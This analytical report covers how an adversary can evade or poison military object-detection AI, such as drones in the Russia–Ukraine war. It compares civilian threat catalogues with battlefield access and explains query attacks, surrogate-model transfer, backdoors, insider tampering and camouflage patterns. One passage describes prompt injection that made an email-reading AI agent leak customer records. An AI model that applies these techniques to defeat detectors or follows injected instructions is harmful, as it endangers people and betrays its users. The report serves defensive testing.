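# Battlefield Access Assumptions for Evasion and Poisoning of Military AI

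## How a military recognition system works and where an adversary can touch it

Military recognition systems are computer programs that find objects in data from cameras, radars and other sensors and assign each one to a class, such as truck, tank or person. Armies run them on drones, ground robots and gun turrets, and on servers that search video. Most current ones are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical settings called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output fits a large set of labelled example images.

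Adversarial machine learning is the study of how an opponent can deliberately cause errors in such programs. In war, the opponent is often the side the program is meant to find, and it can rarely log in to the program. It can still change what the sensors record, interfere with signals in transit, or influence the data used to train the next version. In this report, Blue is the side that fields the recognition system, and Red is the side that tries to mislead it. Russia and Ukraine both field such systems, so each is Blue in some encounters and Red in others.

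### One truck, from sunlight to a decision

When a drone films a truck on a supply road some tens of kilometres behind a front, its camera turns the sunlight reflected by the truck's paint, canvas and dust into an image, which is a grid of numbers. The farther away the truck is, the fewer of those numbers belong to it. A camera with 1,920 pixels across and a 60-degree view covers a strip about 460 metres wide at a range of 400 metres, so an eight-metre truck seen side-on fills about 33 pixels of the width. At a kilometre it fills about 13. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* (2026) gives 300 to 500 metres as the average distance at which the Hornet, a cheap US-made strike drone that Ukraine uses against such trucks, can acquire a target.

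A thermal camera records the heat of a vehicle's engine and tyres. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, so the vehicle's metal, shape and angle matter a great deal and its paint colour hardly matters.

The image goes to the detector, which is the neural network itself. It outputs a list of boxes, each with coordinates, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1, such as "truck, 0.83". Blue's engineers set a threshold, say 0.5, and the software discards every box below it. A lower threshold catches more real trucks but also keeps more sheds mislabeled as trucks.

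A tracker then joins the boxes from successive frames. It predicts where the truck should be a fraction of a second later and looks for the best match there, which lets it bridge a few frames where the detector found nothing. Some trackers don't use classes and follow the patch of image an operator picked, so fooling the detector does not necessarily break the lock. Trackers also fail. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

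The next step, if Blue has it, is fusion, in which software or an analyst compares the track with a radar return, a second drone's video or a satellite picture. Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield management software, collects reports from drones, satellites, fixed cameras and reconnaissance units for this kind of comparison. Its video module marks equipment for people to look at. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says it detects roughly 70 percent of enemy hardware, at about 2.2 seconds per target, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). He gave no false alarm rate. By his figure, about 30 percent of Russian hardware already goes unmarked, for whatever reason.

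The last step is the decision to strike. Okunev (2026), who spent several days with a Hornet crew, describes the sequence in *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*. The operator confirms the target and puts a cursor on the vehicle. The drone then locks on and flies itself to impact, keeping the lock if the driver speeds up or swerves.

### Who decides, as of late 2026

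Accounts conflict on how autonomous these drones are, partly because they date from different months and partly because they confuse what a drone can do with what its crew allows it to do.

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using AI drones at scale and that drones with machine vision still relied on a person to pick the target. It noted an exception, a Russian swarm drone that reportedly selected targets and struck without an operator's approval. A year later, software routinely handled several steps on Ukrainian drones. It compares roads and rivers in the camera view with stored satellite imagery to navigate without GPS, according to the defence ministry account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). It also highlights candidate targets and flies the final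 approach. Air defence is about as automated. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes an interceptor that automates 95 percent of the process, leaving the operator to select a target and order the strike.

Sources differ on who chooses the target. In June 2026 an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov told Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, that the drones can recognise and engage a target without an operator, but that unit policy reserves the decision for the operator. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War mentioned only the capability, saying that the Hornet can select its target independently. These two accounts are compatible, but statements by Ukrainian officials are harder to reconcile.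 According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army*, Tsvok has stressed that Ukraine is not building fully autonomous weapons. Yet at the end of July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister whom President Zelensky had just dismissed, described such a weapon, a drone that chooses targets with no radio link to a pilot. He told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that Ukraine had tested it in strikes in occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it.

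The best-documented Russian case is a strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage. They concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drones had no antennas and carried small commercial Nvidia computers. The strike made out of date a statement from the same month in Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) that every drone still needed at least one operator. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports a strike on Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, and adds that some Russian designs can find, select and hit targets with no operator.

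A person still picks the target on most Ukrainian drones, but software picks it on some Russian drones and on a few Ukrainian ones in trials. Red's disguise has to fool both the operator and the detector if an operator checks the video first, but only the detector if nobody does.

### Misses, false alarms and average precision

A detector can miss a real target (a false negative) or report a non-target as a target (a false positive). Lowering the confidence threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so a fair comparison of two detectors has to cover all thresholds, as average precision (AP) does.

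Suppose the test images contain four trucks and the detector returns five boxes. A tester ranks the boxes by confidence and compares each with the true boxes, usually accepting it if the area it shares with a true box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

| Confidence | A real truck? | Trucks found so far | Boxes correct so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
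| 0.70 | no, a shed | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.40 | no, a hay bale | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 |

The third column shows recall and the fourth shows precision. AP is the average, over all the real trucks, of the precision at the point where the list reaches each one, with zero for any truck it never reaches. Here that is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69, or 69 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. With several classes, mAP is the mean of their APs.

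If Red repaints the second truck so that its score falls from 0.90 to 0.30, AP becomes (1 + 0.67 + 0.60 + 0) / 4, or 57, a drop of 12 points. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector now misses two trucks instead of one. If the paint had lowered the score only to 0.65, AP would still have fallen, but the system would have reported the truck as before. AP is good for comparing detectors and attacks in a laboratory, but a commander needs to know the misses and false alarms at the threshold Blue has set.

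### The second loop: from footage to the next version

Images of the truck may be used for training after the truck itself is gone. Drones and fixed cameras send back video, and Blue's staff choose frames from it, draw boxes around the objects and name them. Engineers then train the network on these frames. The network processes a frame, a formula measures how far its boxes are from the human ones, and the training process adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. This repeats across many thousands of frames. The engineers test the new version on labelled images they held back from training, then send it to the drones, which collect more footage.

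This loop runs fast in wartime. The Azov officer who spoke to Altman said that equipment quickly becomes obsolete and that everything can change in three months; Tsvok likewise told The Strategist that AI systems need constant updating. Footage has therefore become something to trade. In May 2026 Fedorov offered foreign partners the chance to train their models on "real data from a modern war", as The Insider (2026) quotes him. Not all training material comes from the front. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had learned its targets in virtual reality. Some material may come from the other side's public. The analyst Ivan Luzghin, cited by Kryzhanivska, argues that Russia uses civilian footage of its strikes on Kyiv to assess the damage and calibrate its guidance, though this is his interpretation and not a documented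 procedure.

The two loops give Red two kinds of attack. Evasion changes the input to a finished model to cause errors, without changing the model itself. Poisoning changes the data a model learns from, so that the trained model makes errors. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that causes errors only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular marking, is in the picture. Evasion can work the same day, but poisoning can't take effect until the next version of the model, and Red may never find out whether its material got past the people who select and label the frames.

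### Access, knowledge and goal

Access is what Red can touch. Three places on the chain lie within its reach from outside.

The first place Red can interfere is the scene. Red owns the truck and can paint it, cover it, park it under trees or put a dummy beside it; in 2026 Russian crews began painting zebra stripes on theirs. The second is the signal. Red can jam a radio link, return false radar echoes, or broadcast a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal. Greater autonomy leaves Red fewer signals to interfere with, since a drone may have no radio link to jam, but it doesn't remove them all. Autonomy can also make interference dangerous for bystanders. In December 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, explained that a jammed Russian drone may keep searching for a target while its fuel lasts or, under another setting, strike wherever it is (*Росія дедалі частіше б’є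 по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, 2026, a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting). The third place is the collected data. Whatever Red shows to Blue's cameras for long enough may end up in Blue's training set, and so may pictures that Red puts where Blue gathers public imagery.

Red usually cannot reach two other parts of the system. The first is the query interface, through which a user sends the model an input and reads its output. Blue's detector runs inside a drone or on a closed network, so Red cannot submit a thousand trial paint schemes and compare the scores. Red sees only whether its trucks are destroyed. This feedback is slow, comes at the loss of vehicles, and depends on many factors besides the paint. The second is Blue's own networks, code and stored training data, which Red could reach only through an employee, a supplier or a successful intrusion. Such breaches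 happen in wars, but preventing them is more a job for counter-intelligence than for the people who test detectors.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has the model's design and weights, and a black-box attacker has neither. An opposing army will usually fall somewhere between the two. It may know the camera, the likely family of detector and the classes Blue cares about, and it can design its attack on its own stand-in model.

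Capture moves Red along that scale. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, and that they could read its terrain images and the types of target it had been trained to recognise. Ukraine, which was Red in this case, learned a good deal but could not alter the next drone. If a captured computer also contains a working detector, Red can test images on it for as long as it likes, though only on the version that drone carried. The Azov officer clearly has capture in mind too, since he refused to name some of his drones until the enemy had got hold of one.

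Red's goal determines which error it tries to cause. Hiding a supply column requires false negatives, making Blue waste its drones requires false positives, and a third aim is to have a tank reported as something less worth hitting. Findings about one goal do not carry over to the others. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects. They concluded that many are infeasible in the field because they require too much knowledge or impractical access, and that ordinary techniques are often cheaper and more effective. The study predates the mass use of AI-guided drones, and it is reassuring only about elaborate attacks. Red can also alter the scene with a net or a coat of paint, neither of which requires knowledge of Blue's model.

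## What civilian threat catalogues assume about access

Engineers who want to know how someone might attack an AI system often start from a published catalogue. The best known is MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public database of attack techniques and recorded cases. MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The other standard reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

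Both catalogues serve mainly civilian users. MITRE (2026) names National Australia Bank, Siemens, Standard Chartered and Verizon Business among the participants in the project expanding ATLAS. Customers and staff reach such companies' models over a network, and attackers usually do too.

### What an attacker needs for each entry

ATLAS has sixteen stages, which follow an intruder through a computer network. The intruder gathers information, gets in, steals passwords, moves to other machines and does damage. A truck crew on a supply road skips most of these stages. It may learn something about Blue's drones and buy paint, then go straight to the damage stage.

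Under the stage AI Model Access, MITRE lists four ways an attacker can reach a model: sending it inputs through a programming interface (an API), using a product that contains it, possessing a full copy, and "Physical Environment Access". Red normally has only the last. The July 2026 release still lists it, in three sentences and with no sub-techniques. According to the entry, if a model works on data from the real world, an attacker can influence it where the sensors collect that data. The entry doesn't cover distance, viewing angle, weather or how many sensors are watching. By comparison, the entry on supply-chain compromise has six sub-techniques, from hardware to add-on tools for AI agents.

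The database has a little more physical detail elsewhere. Among the things an attacker may buy or make, MITRE lists printed patterns, disguises and decoys, as well as laser pointers and light bulbs for degrading a sensor. Another entry describes flooding a system with junk that increases detections and wastes analysts' time, much as a field of dummy tanks does.

The two recorded cases that show physical access most clearly also depend on digital access. In one, a team used a valid account to query a commercial face identification service and find out which people it could recognise, then fooled it with a printed patch. In the other, researchers hid a backdoor in phone apps that an object in front of the camera would trigger, but an attacker would first have to get the altered app onto the victim's phone. A truck crew can't query the model or install altered software.

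ATLAS is growing fast, but mostly in areas other than battlefield access. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques as of September 2025, and the July 2026 release has about 100. Many of the additions concern AI agents, which are programs that use tools and act on a user's behalf. That focus is reasonable for a database whose contributors are banks and software firms.

Vassilev and colleagues define six attacker capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model, the source code and the test data (the inputs to the finished model). The fifth is query access. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels.

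This list does not include control of the physical scene. Painting a truck is a weak form of test data control, since Red changes the object but does not control the resulting pixels. The NIST taxonomy includes physical attacks, such as eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition and stickers that defeat a road sign classifier, but puts them under white-box evasion, where the attacker has the whole model. Attackers who lack the model come under black-box evasion, where they can query it. Red usually has neither the model nor a way to query it.

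The label limit suits Red's position better, because Red supplies the scene and Blue's annotators label it. Vassilev and colleagues consider this realistic and cite malware, where attackers submit files to shared platforms and antivirus software labels them. They also describe software that detects cyberattacks on industrial control systems. Engineers often retrain this software on data from the running plant, so an attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during collection can teach it to ignore a real attack later. Of the NIST examples, this is the closest to an army that trains on its own drone footage.

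The table sorts representative entries by the access they require.

| Access | Entries in MITRE's database | Terms in Vassilev and colleagues | Wartime counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | AI Model Inference API Access; Black-Box Optimization | Query access; black-box evasion | None for a detector on a drone or closed network, unless its outputs leak or it shares a model with a public service |
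| Insiders and suppliers | Valid Accounts; AI Supply Chain Compromise; Full AI Model Access | Model control; source code control | Recruited staff, maintenance crews, labelling contractors, network intrusions |
| Public data | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts; Training Data Poisoning | Training data control, often with a label limit | Public imagery that Blue gathers; by extension, scenes staged for Blue's own cameras |
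| Physical environment | Physical Environment Access; Physical Countermeasures | Physically realizable attacks; a weak form of test data control | Red's everyday position: its vehicles, its ground and the signals it can send |

The access that civilian threat catalogues assume matches battlefield conditions well for insiders and public data. MITRE records a case in which someone uploaded altered copies of a ransomware program to a platform that security companies use. Several companies' products then began to flag those copies as ransomware, although most of the files could not run. The uploader needed no access to the companies' networks. The match is poor for queries, which much of the research on attacking unfamiliar models relies on.

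### How a query attack works

A query attack is a search by trial and error. Suppose Blue's truck detector sat behind a public web service that returned confidence scores. Red uploads a photograph of a truck and gets a score of 0.83. It alters some pixels slightly and uploads the photograph again. If the score drops to 0.82, Red keeps the change, and if the score rises, Red tries a different one. Red repeats this until the score falls below Blue's threshold of 0.5 and the service no longer reports a truck.

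The search goes faster if Red knows which way to push each pixel. Anyone who has the model can calculate this directly. Everyone else can estimate it by raising one number in the image by a small amount *h*, querying, lowering it by the same amount and querying again:

slope ≈ (score with the number raised − score with it lowered) / 2*h*

A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Estimating how the score changes with each one takes 301,056 queries, and the attack must repeat this many times. Practical attacks therefore alter many numbers at once, for example by adding random patterns to the whole image and averaging their effects on the score.

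Some services return a label but no score. Red can then start from a picture that the model labels "no truck", such as an empty field, and blend it step by step towards the truck photograph. Red queries the model after every step and undoes any step that changes the label to "truck". The final picture looks like a truck to a person, but the model still labels it "no truck".

Recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A service that handles 30 images a second would answer that many in about half a minute. But the figure is for attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker can set every pixel of one picture exactly. A paint scheme has to work in thousands of pictures taken from different ranges and angles, so finding one this way would probably take many more queries.

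An attacker can also use queries to copy a model. MITRE describes researchers who sent sentences to public translation services, trained their own model on the translations and used this copy to design misleading inputs. Those inputs also worked on the real services.

### Why a drone gives no answers

An attacker can upload any image to a web service, but a detector on a drone gets its images from the drone's camera. Red can only place something like a truck in the camera's view, and the range, light and dust will differ on the next pass. Those differences would hide the tiny changes in score that a query attack relies on. Red also can't see the score, which stays on board or goes to Blue's operator. A detector on a classified network likewise gets its images only from Blue's sensors.

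What Red does see is which trucks come back, and some arithmetic shows how little it can learn that way. Suppose Blue's drones hit half of the plain trucks they attack, and a new paint scheme cuts this to 40 percent. The usual statistical standard allows a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect that is not there and demands an 80 percent chance of noticing one that is. By that standard, the number of trucks Red must expose in each colour is about

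7.84 × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* and *q* are the two hit rates. With 0.5 and 0.4 this gives about 384 plain trucks and 384 painted ones, to judge a single scheme. If the paint cut the hit rate to 20 percent, 36 of each would be enough. An army can therefore find out from its losses that something works very well, but it cannot refine a pattern in small steps as a query attack does. The calculation is also generous to Red, because it assumes that nothing else changes in the meantime, including Blue's software.

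A model's outputs can leak to an attacker. ProofPoint, an email security company, left its filter's scores in the headers of the messages it had checked. MITRE records that researchers sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and used them to train a copy of the model. The military equivalent would be a drone that transmits video with the detector's boxes drawn on it, over a link that Red can intercept. Red would then see how the detector scored its trucks, but it could not choose which images the detector processed, as it could if it had captured the detector.

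### The argument over realistic attackers

Researchers in the field have complained for years that they study the wrong attackers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued at length in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defending models mostly dealt with "toy games" unrelated to any actual security problem.

Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticized a rule that most of those papers shared, under which the attacker receives a picture he did not choose and may change it only a little, often too little for a person to notice. They asked who actually operates under that rule. Their counterexample was a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past copy-detection software. He crops the picture or films a television screen, and his viewers put up with it. They asked anyone studying a set of rules for security reasons to give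 at least one realistic example of an attacker bound by them.

Red's truck is much like the boxing match. It must still work as a truck, but it does not have to look unpainted. If an operator checks the video, the truck must also get past a person, but that person has never seen it without its paint and has nothing to compare it with. Russian crews' zebra stripes would completely break the small-change rule.

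Gilmer and colleagues also asked who moves first. If the attacker moves first with a fixed method, the defender can collect examples and retrain, but an attacker who can study the defender's latest model can keep adapting. Red and Blue take turns, so footage of any striped truck that escapes may become training data for Blue. Red cannot query Blue's model, so it learns that Blue has adapted only when its own losses rise.

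Some later evidence supports them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that someone had deliberately altered to fool it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, and none of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. But the sample held only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed a more elaborate attack that left the detector confidently wrong.

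Vassilev and colleagues defend the study of attackers who know everything about the system. Many defences that withstood weak attackers have failed against stronger ones. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, broke 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. A tester who gives the attacker only realistic powers may approve a defence that fails once Red learns slightly more than expected.

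This is a good argument about the attacker's knowledge, but it does not justify the small-change rule. Worst-case tests usually assume an attacker who knows the model perfectly but can make only small changes to the image. Red knows much less but can repaint the whole vehicle, so a detector that passes such a test may still miss a truck covered in brushwood.

Since 2025 MITRE has responded to doubts about realism by labelling each technique "Feasible" if researchers have made it work, "Demonstrated" if someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "Realized" if actual attackers have used it. Physical Environment Access is "Demonstrated" and API access is "Realized". These grades depend on which cases MITRE has collected and how it classifies them. In one case, a man got unemployment money with forged identities, wearing wigs in the photographs. MITRE classifies this as the use of a product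 because he uploaded the photographs to an identity-checking service.

### Where the civilian assumptions hold in war

Much of what the catalogues contain applies directly to armies, because they employ people, buy software and connect computers to networks. An insider could help Red more than any amount of observation. In one exercise that MITRE records, a team logged in to an organisation's network with a valid account, found the model file and the training data, and copied both. It then designed misleading inputs on its own machines. If a soldier or contractor copied a detector once, Red could likewise compute a paint scheme against the real weights with no further contact. The copy would become outdated when Blue replaced the model, which may happen within a few months on the Ukrainian front.

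Frequent updates also give more people physical access to the model. Someone has to load each new version onto each drone, and a person who can connect a cable to the drone's computer for ten minutes unobserved may be able to copy or replace the model. Drone units do this work in workshops near the front, and repairs give still more people access. Encrypting the model would make copying harder, but the drone that struck the Zaporizhzhia petrol station carried an unencrypted computer, so at least some units don't use encryption.

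Attackers can also go through suppliers. MITRE points out that organisations often hire outside firms to label their data and that an attacker can corrupt the labels there. This would remove the label limit for Red, since a bribed annotator could mark striped trucks as farm machinery. MITRE also notes that many organisations download a model from an outside source and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller private dataset. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily clean a tampered model. Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors that researchers built to survive when the new owner retrains only the last few layers on clean data.

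An attacker can regain query access in the same way. Many applications run on the same few commercial models and share their weaknesses, as MITRE observes, so an attacker can look for a flaw through an ordinary account and then use it against another application. If Blue's headquarters used a commercial language model to summarise reports, Red could sign up for the public version and practise attacks on it.

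Red would still have to get its text in front of Blue's copy of the model, but it may not need a login to do so. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had written them. MITRE records a case in which researchers emailed an organisation's support address, worked out that an AI agent was reading the inbox, and used further emails to get it to send them customer records. Software that sorts intercepted messages or social media posts also takes in text the enemy wrote. Red would probably never see a reply, so it would have to get the wording right in advance.

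The same reasoning applies to the detector on the drone. According to MITRE, organisations often train a publicly available network design on their own data. If Blue has done this, Red can download a similar model even though it cannot query Blue's detector.

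## Building an attack without querying the target model

Red can train or download its own detector, design an attack against it, and use that attack on Blue's detector. Researchers call Red's detector a stand-in or surrogate model. An attack transfers if it was designed on one model and also works on another.

### From a guess to a painted truck

The attacker starts by guessing Blue's design. A drone's small computer has to process video as it arrives, which favours the YOLO ("you only look once") family. These public detectors find and classify all objects in a single pass through the network. The main alternatives are Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions that might hold an object and then classifies each one, and transformers such as DETR, which relate every part of the image to every other part.

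Red then needs images like those Blue trained on. Some such images are public. In their own trial, Zhang and colleagues at RAND trained vehicle detectors on xView and Cars Overhead With Context, two published collections of overhead images. Red can also film its own trucks from its own drones, at any height and in any weather, and it knows the correct label for every frame.

Once Red has trained a stand-in on these pictures, it can calculate how the "truck" score responds to every number in an image with one pass forwards through the network and one back. A query attack has to estimate this bit by bit. Red's computer changes the pattern slightly to lower the average score across many pictures of the truck, and repeats this thousands of times. Computing power is not a major obstacle. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*,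 needed about three and a half hours per patch on one high-end gaming graphics card.

Before painting anything, Red can test the pattern on detectors it didn't use in the design. The test is informative only if those detectors resemble Blue's, which Red can't check.

### Why attacks transfer

An attack on one network often works on another that was trained separately and has different weights. The usual explanation is that both learned from similar pictures. An experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) supports this. The researchers altered photographs so slightly that people would hardly notice, but enough to make an existing network assign a wrong class. They then relabelled each photograph with that wrong class, so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person.

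A new network trained only on this collection still classified 44 percent of normal test photographs correctly, in a ten-class test where guessing gives 10 percent. The tiny alterations must therefore have carried information about the classes, in fine patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs. The researchers then trained five network designs on such a collection. Attacks made on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the collection. If Red's stand-in and Blue's detector have learned the same fine patterns, they share the same weak points.

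The overlap between two models can be expressed as an angle. Suppose Red changes an image by a small step of length *ε* in the direction that raises the stand-in's error fastest. The error of Blue's model then rises by about

*ε* × *g* × cos *θ*

where *g* is how steeply the error of Blue's model can rise and *θ* is the angle between the steepest directions of the two models. At 0 degrees Red does as well as if it had Blue's model, and at 90 degrees the step achieves nothing. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports that on images of handwritten digits this cosine was a good guide to how similar the attacks on two models would be. Red can't compute it, because it needs Blue's model, but Blue's testers can compute it for any public detector they suspect Red might use. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so for a coat of paint it gives at best a rough ranking.

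An attack fails to transfer when its optimisation exploits features that only the stand-in model has learned. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) distinguishes these imperceptible, model-specific features from those that most models learn and that match what people see. Transfer can also fail because the images differ. According to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), patches trained on low-resolution images usually do poorly in high-resolution driving scenes.

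Blue can make a transferred attack more likely to fail with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that attacks made on ordinary image classifiers do not transfer to classifiers hardened this way. Red could harden its stand-in too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that even simple attacks transfer better among hardened classifiers than among ordinary ones, including across different designs.

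Researchers disagree about whether a hardened stand-in also helps against an ordinary target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that it does, because attacks made on it aim at features that most models use. *RobustBlack* found that it makes the attack less effective. On detectors, evidence from Bayer and colleagues leans towards the first view. In two of their four set-ups, patches made against a hardened YOLOv10 did clearly more damage to 21 unhardened detectors than patches made against the ordinary version. Red would still have to guess whether Blue had hardened its model.

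### RAND's knowledge experiment

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. Blue's model was a small image classifier with 73 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Red altered the test photographs digitally, moving every pixel value one small step in the direction it had calculated.

| What Red had | Blue's accuracy under attack | Points lost |
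|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% | 65 |
| Training data and network design | 10% | 63 |
| Network design only | 15% | 58 |
| Training data only | 16% | 57 |
| Neither data nor design | 18% | 55 |

An outsider thus did most of the damage that an attacker with perfect knowledge could do. Red lost only 2 points when the team blurred the outsider's training pictures to imitate a different camera.

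The experiment probably understates how much Red's lack of knowledge would weaken an attack in the field. All five attacks cut Blue's accuracy to nearly 10 percent, the score expected from guessing, which leaves little room for differences between them. Red's mistake about the design was also mild. In the data-only case, it used the same kind of network as Blue, with 32 hidden layers instead of 64. Confusing YOLO with a transformer would be a bigger error. Red also set every pixel directly, which an attacker painting a real object cannot do. In RAND's drone trial, printed patches designed with full knowledge of the models stopped working above about 100 feet. Zhang and colleagues cautioned that results would vary from case to case and urged the US Department of Defense to repeat the test on its production models.

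### Transfer between modern detectors

Results from newer studies of detectors vary widely. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested seven earlier wearable patterns meant to avoid detection, all made on YOLOv2, an early member of the YOLO family. The patterns hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 40 to 69 percent of cases. Three versions released between 2023 and 2025 (v8, v10 and v12) still found 92 to 98 percent of people wearing six of the patterns, and 83 to 93 percent of those wearing the seventh, AdvReal. *AdvSerial*'s own pattern, also made on YOLOv2, reduced the share found to 64 percent on v8 and 67 percent on v10, but v12 still found 92 percent.

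Guessing the wrong model family can make an attack much less effective. In one comparison by Huang and colleagues, patterns made on YOLO models hid people from Faster R-CNN in only 4 to 30 percent of cases, and a plain white patch did so in about 5 percent. Patterns made on a transformer worked on YOLO models in about 74 percent of cases, while YOLO patterns worked on the transformer in 16 to 62 percent. So the choice of stand-in model matters even when it comes from the wrong family. However, elsewhere in the same paper, a pattern made on YOLOv2 has a 79 percent success rate against Faster R-CNN, which is hard to reconcile with the 4 to 30 percent. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also reports strong transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions. Some patterns do transfer poorly between families, but no one has established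 how large the effect is.

Textures that cover a whole vehicle have transferred better than patches. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) computed a texture for a simulated car using only YOLOv3, then tested it on five detectors not used in the design.

| Detector | Type | AP, plain car | AP, textured car |
|---|---|---|---|
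| YOLOv3 (the stand-in) | single pass | 90 | 2 |
| YOLOX | single pass | 95 | 23 |
| Faster R-CNN | two stages | 96 | 15 |
| Mask R-CNN | two stages | 98 | 28 |
| DETR | transformer | 98 | 6 |
| PVT | transformer | 90 | 28 |

In this simulation, the model family made little difference. But the simulated camera was at most 15 metres from the car, whereas a Hornet acquires its target at 300 to 500 metres.

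*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) comes closer to a drone's view, using aerial photographs of New Zealand in which each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres of ground. Software recoloured the cars to match their surroundings and to fool Faster R-CNN. The AP of YOLOv8, which the researchers had not used in the design, fell from 95 to 19. However, the software produced a new colour scheme for every photograph, whereas a real truck would keep the same paint as its surroundings changed. Some of the effect is probably ordinary camouflage, which would hurt any detector regardless of which stand-in model Red used.

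Other results are weaker. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), camouflage-like patterns lowered average precision across several YOLO versions by about 0.37 on average, on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with reference patterns. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches not optimised for detectors had little effect, lowering YOLOv11's score from 46 to 42. Adding image noise lowered it to 26, but noise harms detectors even without a patch.

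Much of this evidence comes from tests that favor Red. Huang, Liang, Bayer and their colleagues all used detectors trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The stand-in and target had therefore learned from the same pictures, so in RAND's terms Red already had the training data. Bayer and colleagues call their test a "gray box" for this reason. A detector trained on front-line video would differ more from Red's stand-in, though less so if Blue had fine-tuned a COCO-trained model. *RobustBlack* lists that kind of shared origin among the factors that help attacks transfer. Blue most needs to know how well a texture made on a public detector works against one trained on military footage, and it can measure this in its own laboratory.

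### What Red can learn in wartime

Red can narrow its guesses with information that Blue's side publishes or loses, such as company announcements. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the firm Enabled Intelligence is to use 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine to train AI models. Such a statement reveals the landscape, season and vehicle types in a model's training data, but not the footage itself.

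Strike videos show the sensor's resolution, the angle of approach and the distance at which the software locks on. They also show errors, such as the Lancet that swerved into debris in January 2024. But armies choose which videos to release and have little reason to publish attacks that failed because of a disguise.

An army's own recordings can fill part of the gap in training data. In October 2026 Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* described a Russian defence ministry service that gives developers data on the combat use of drones so that they can improve Russian drones. The same data would also be suitable for training a stand-in for a Ukrainian detector, since it shows the same fields and roads, and both armies drive many vehicles of Soviet design.

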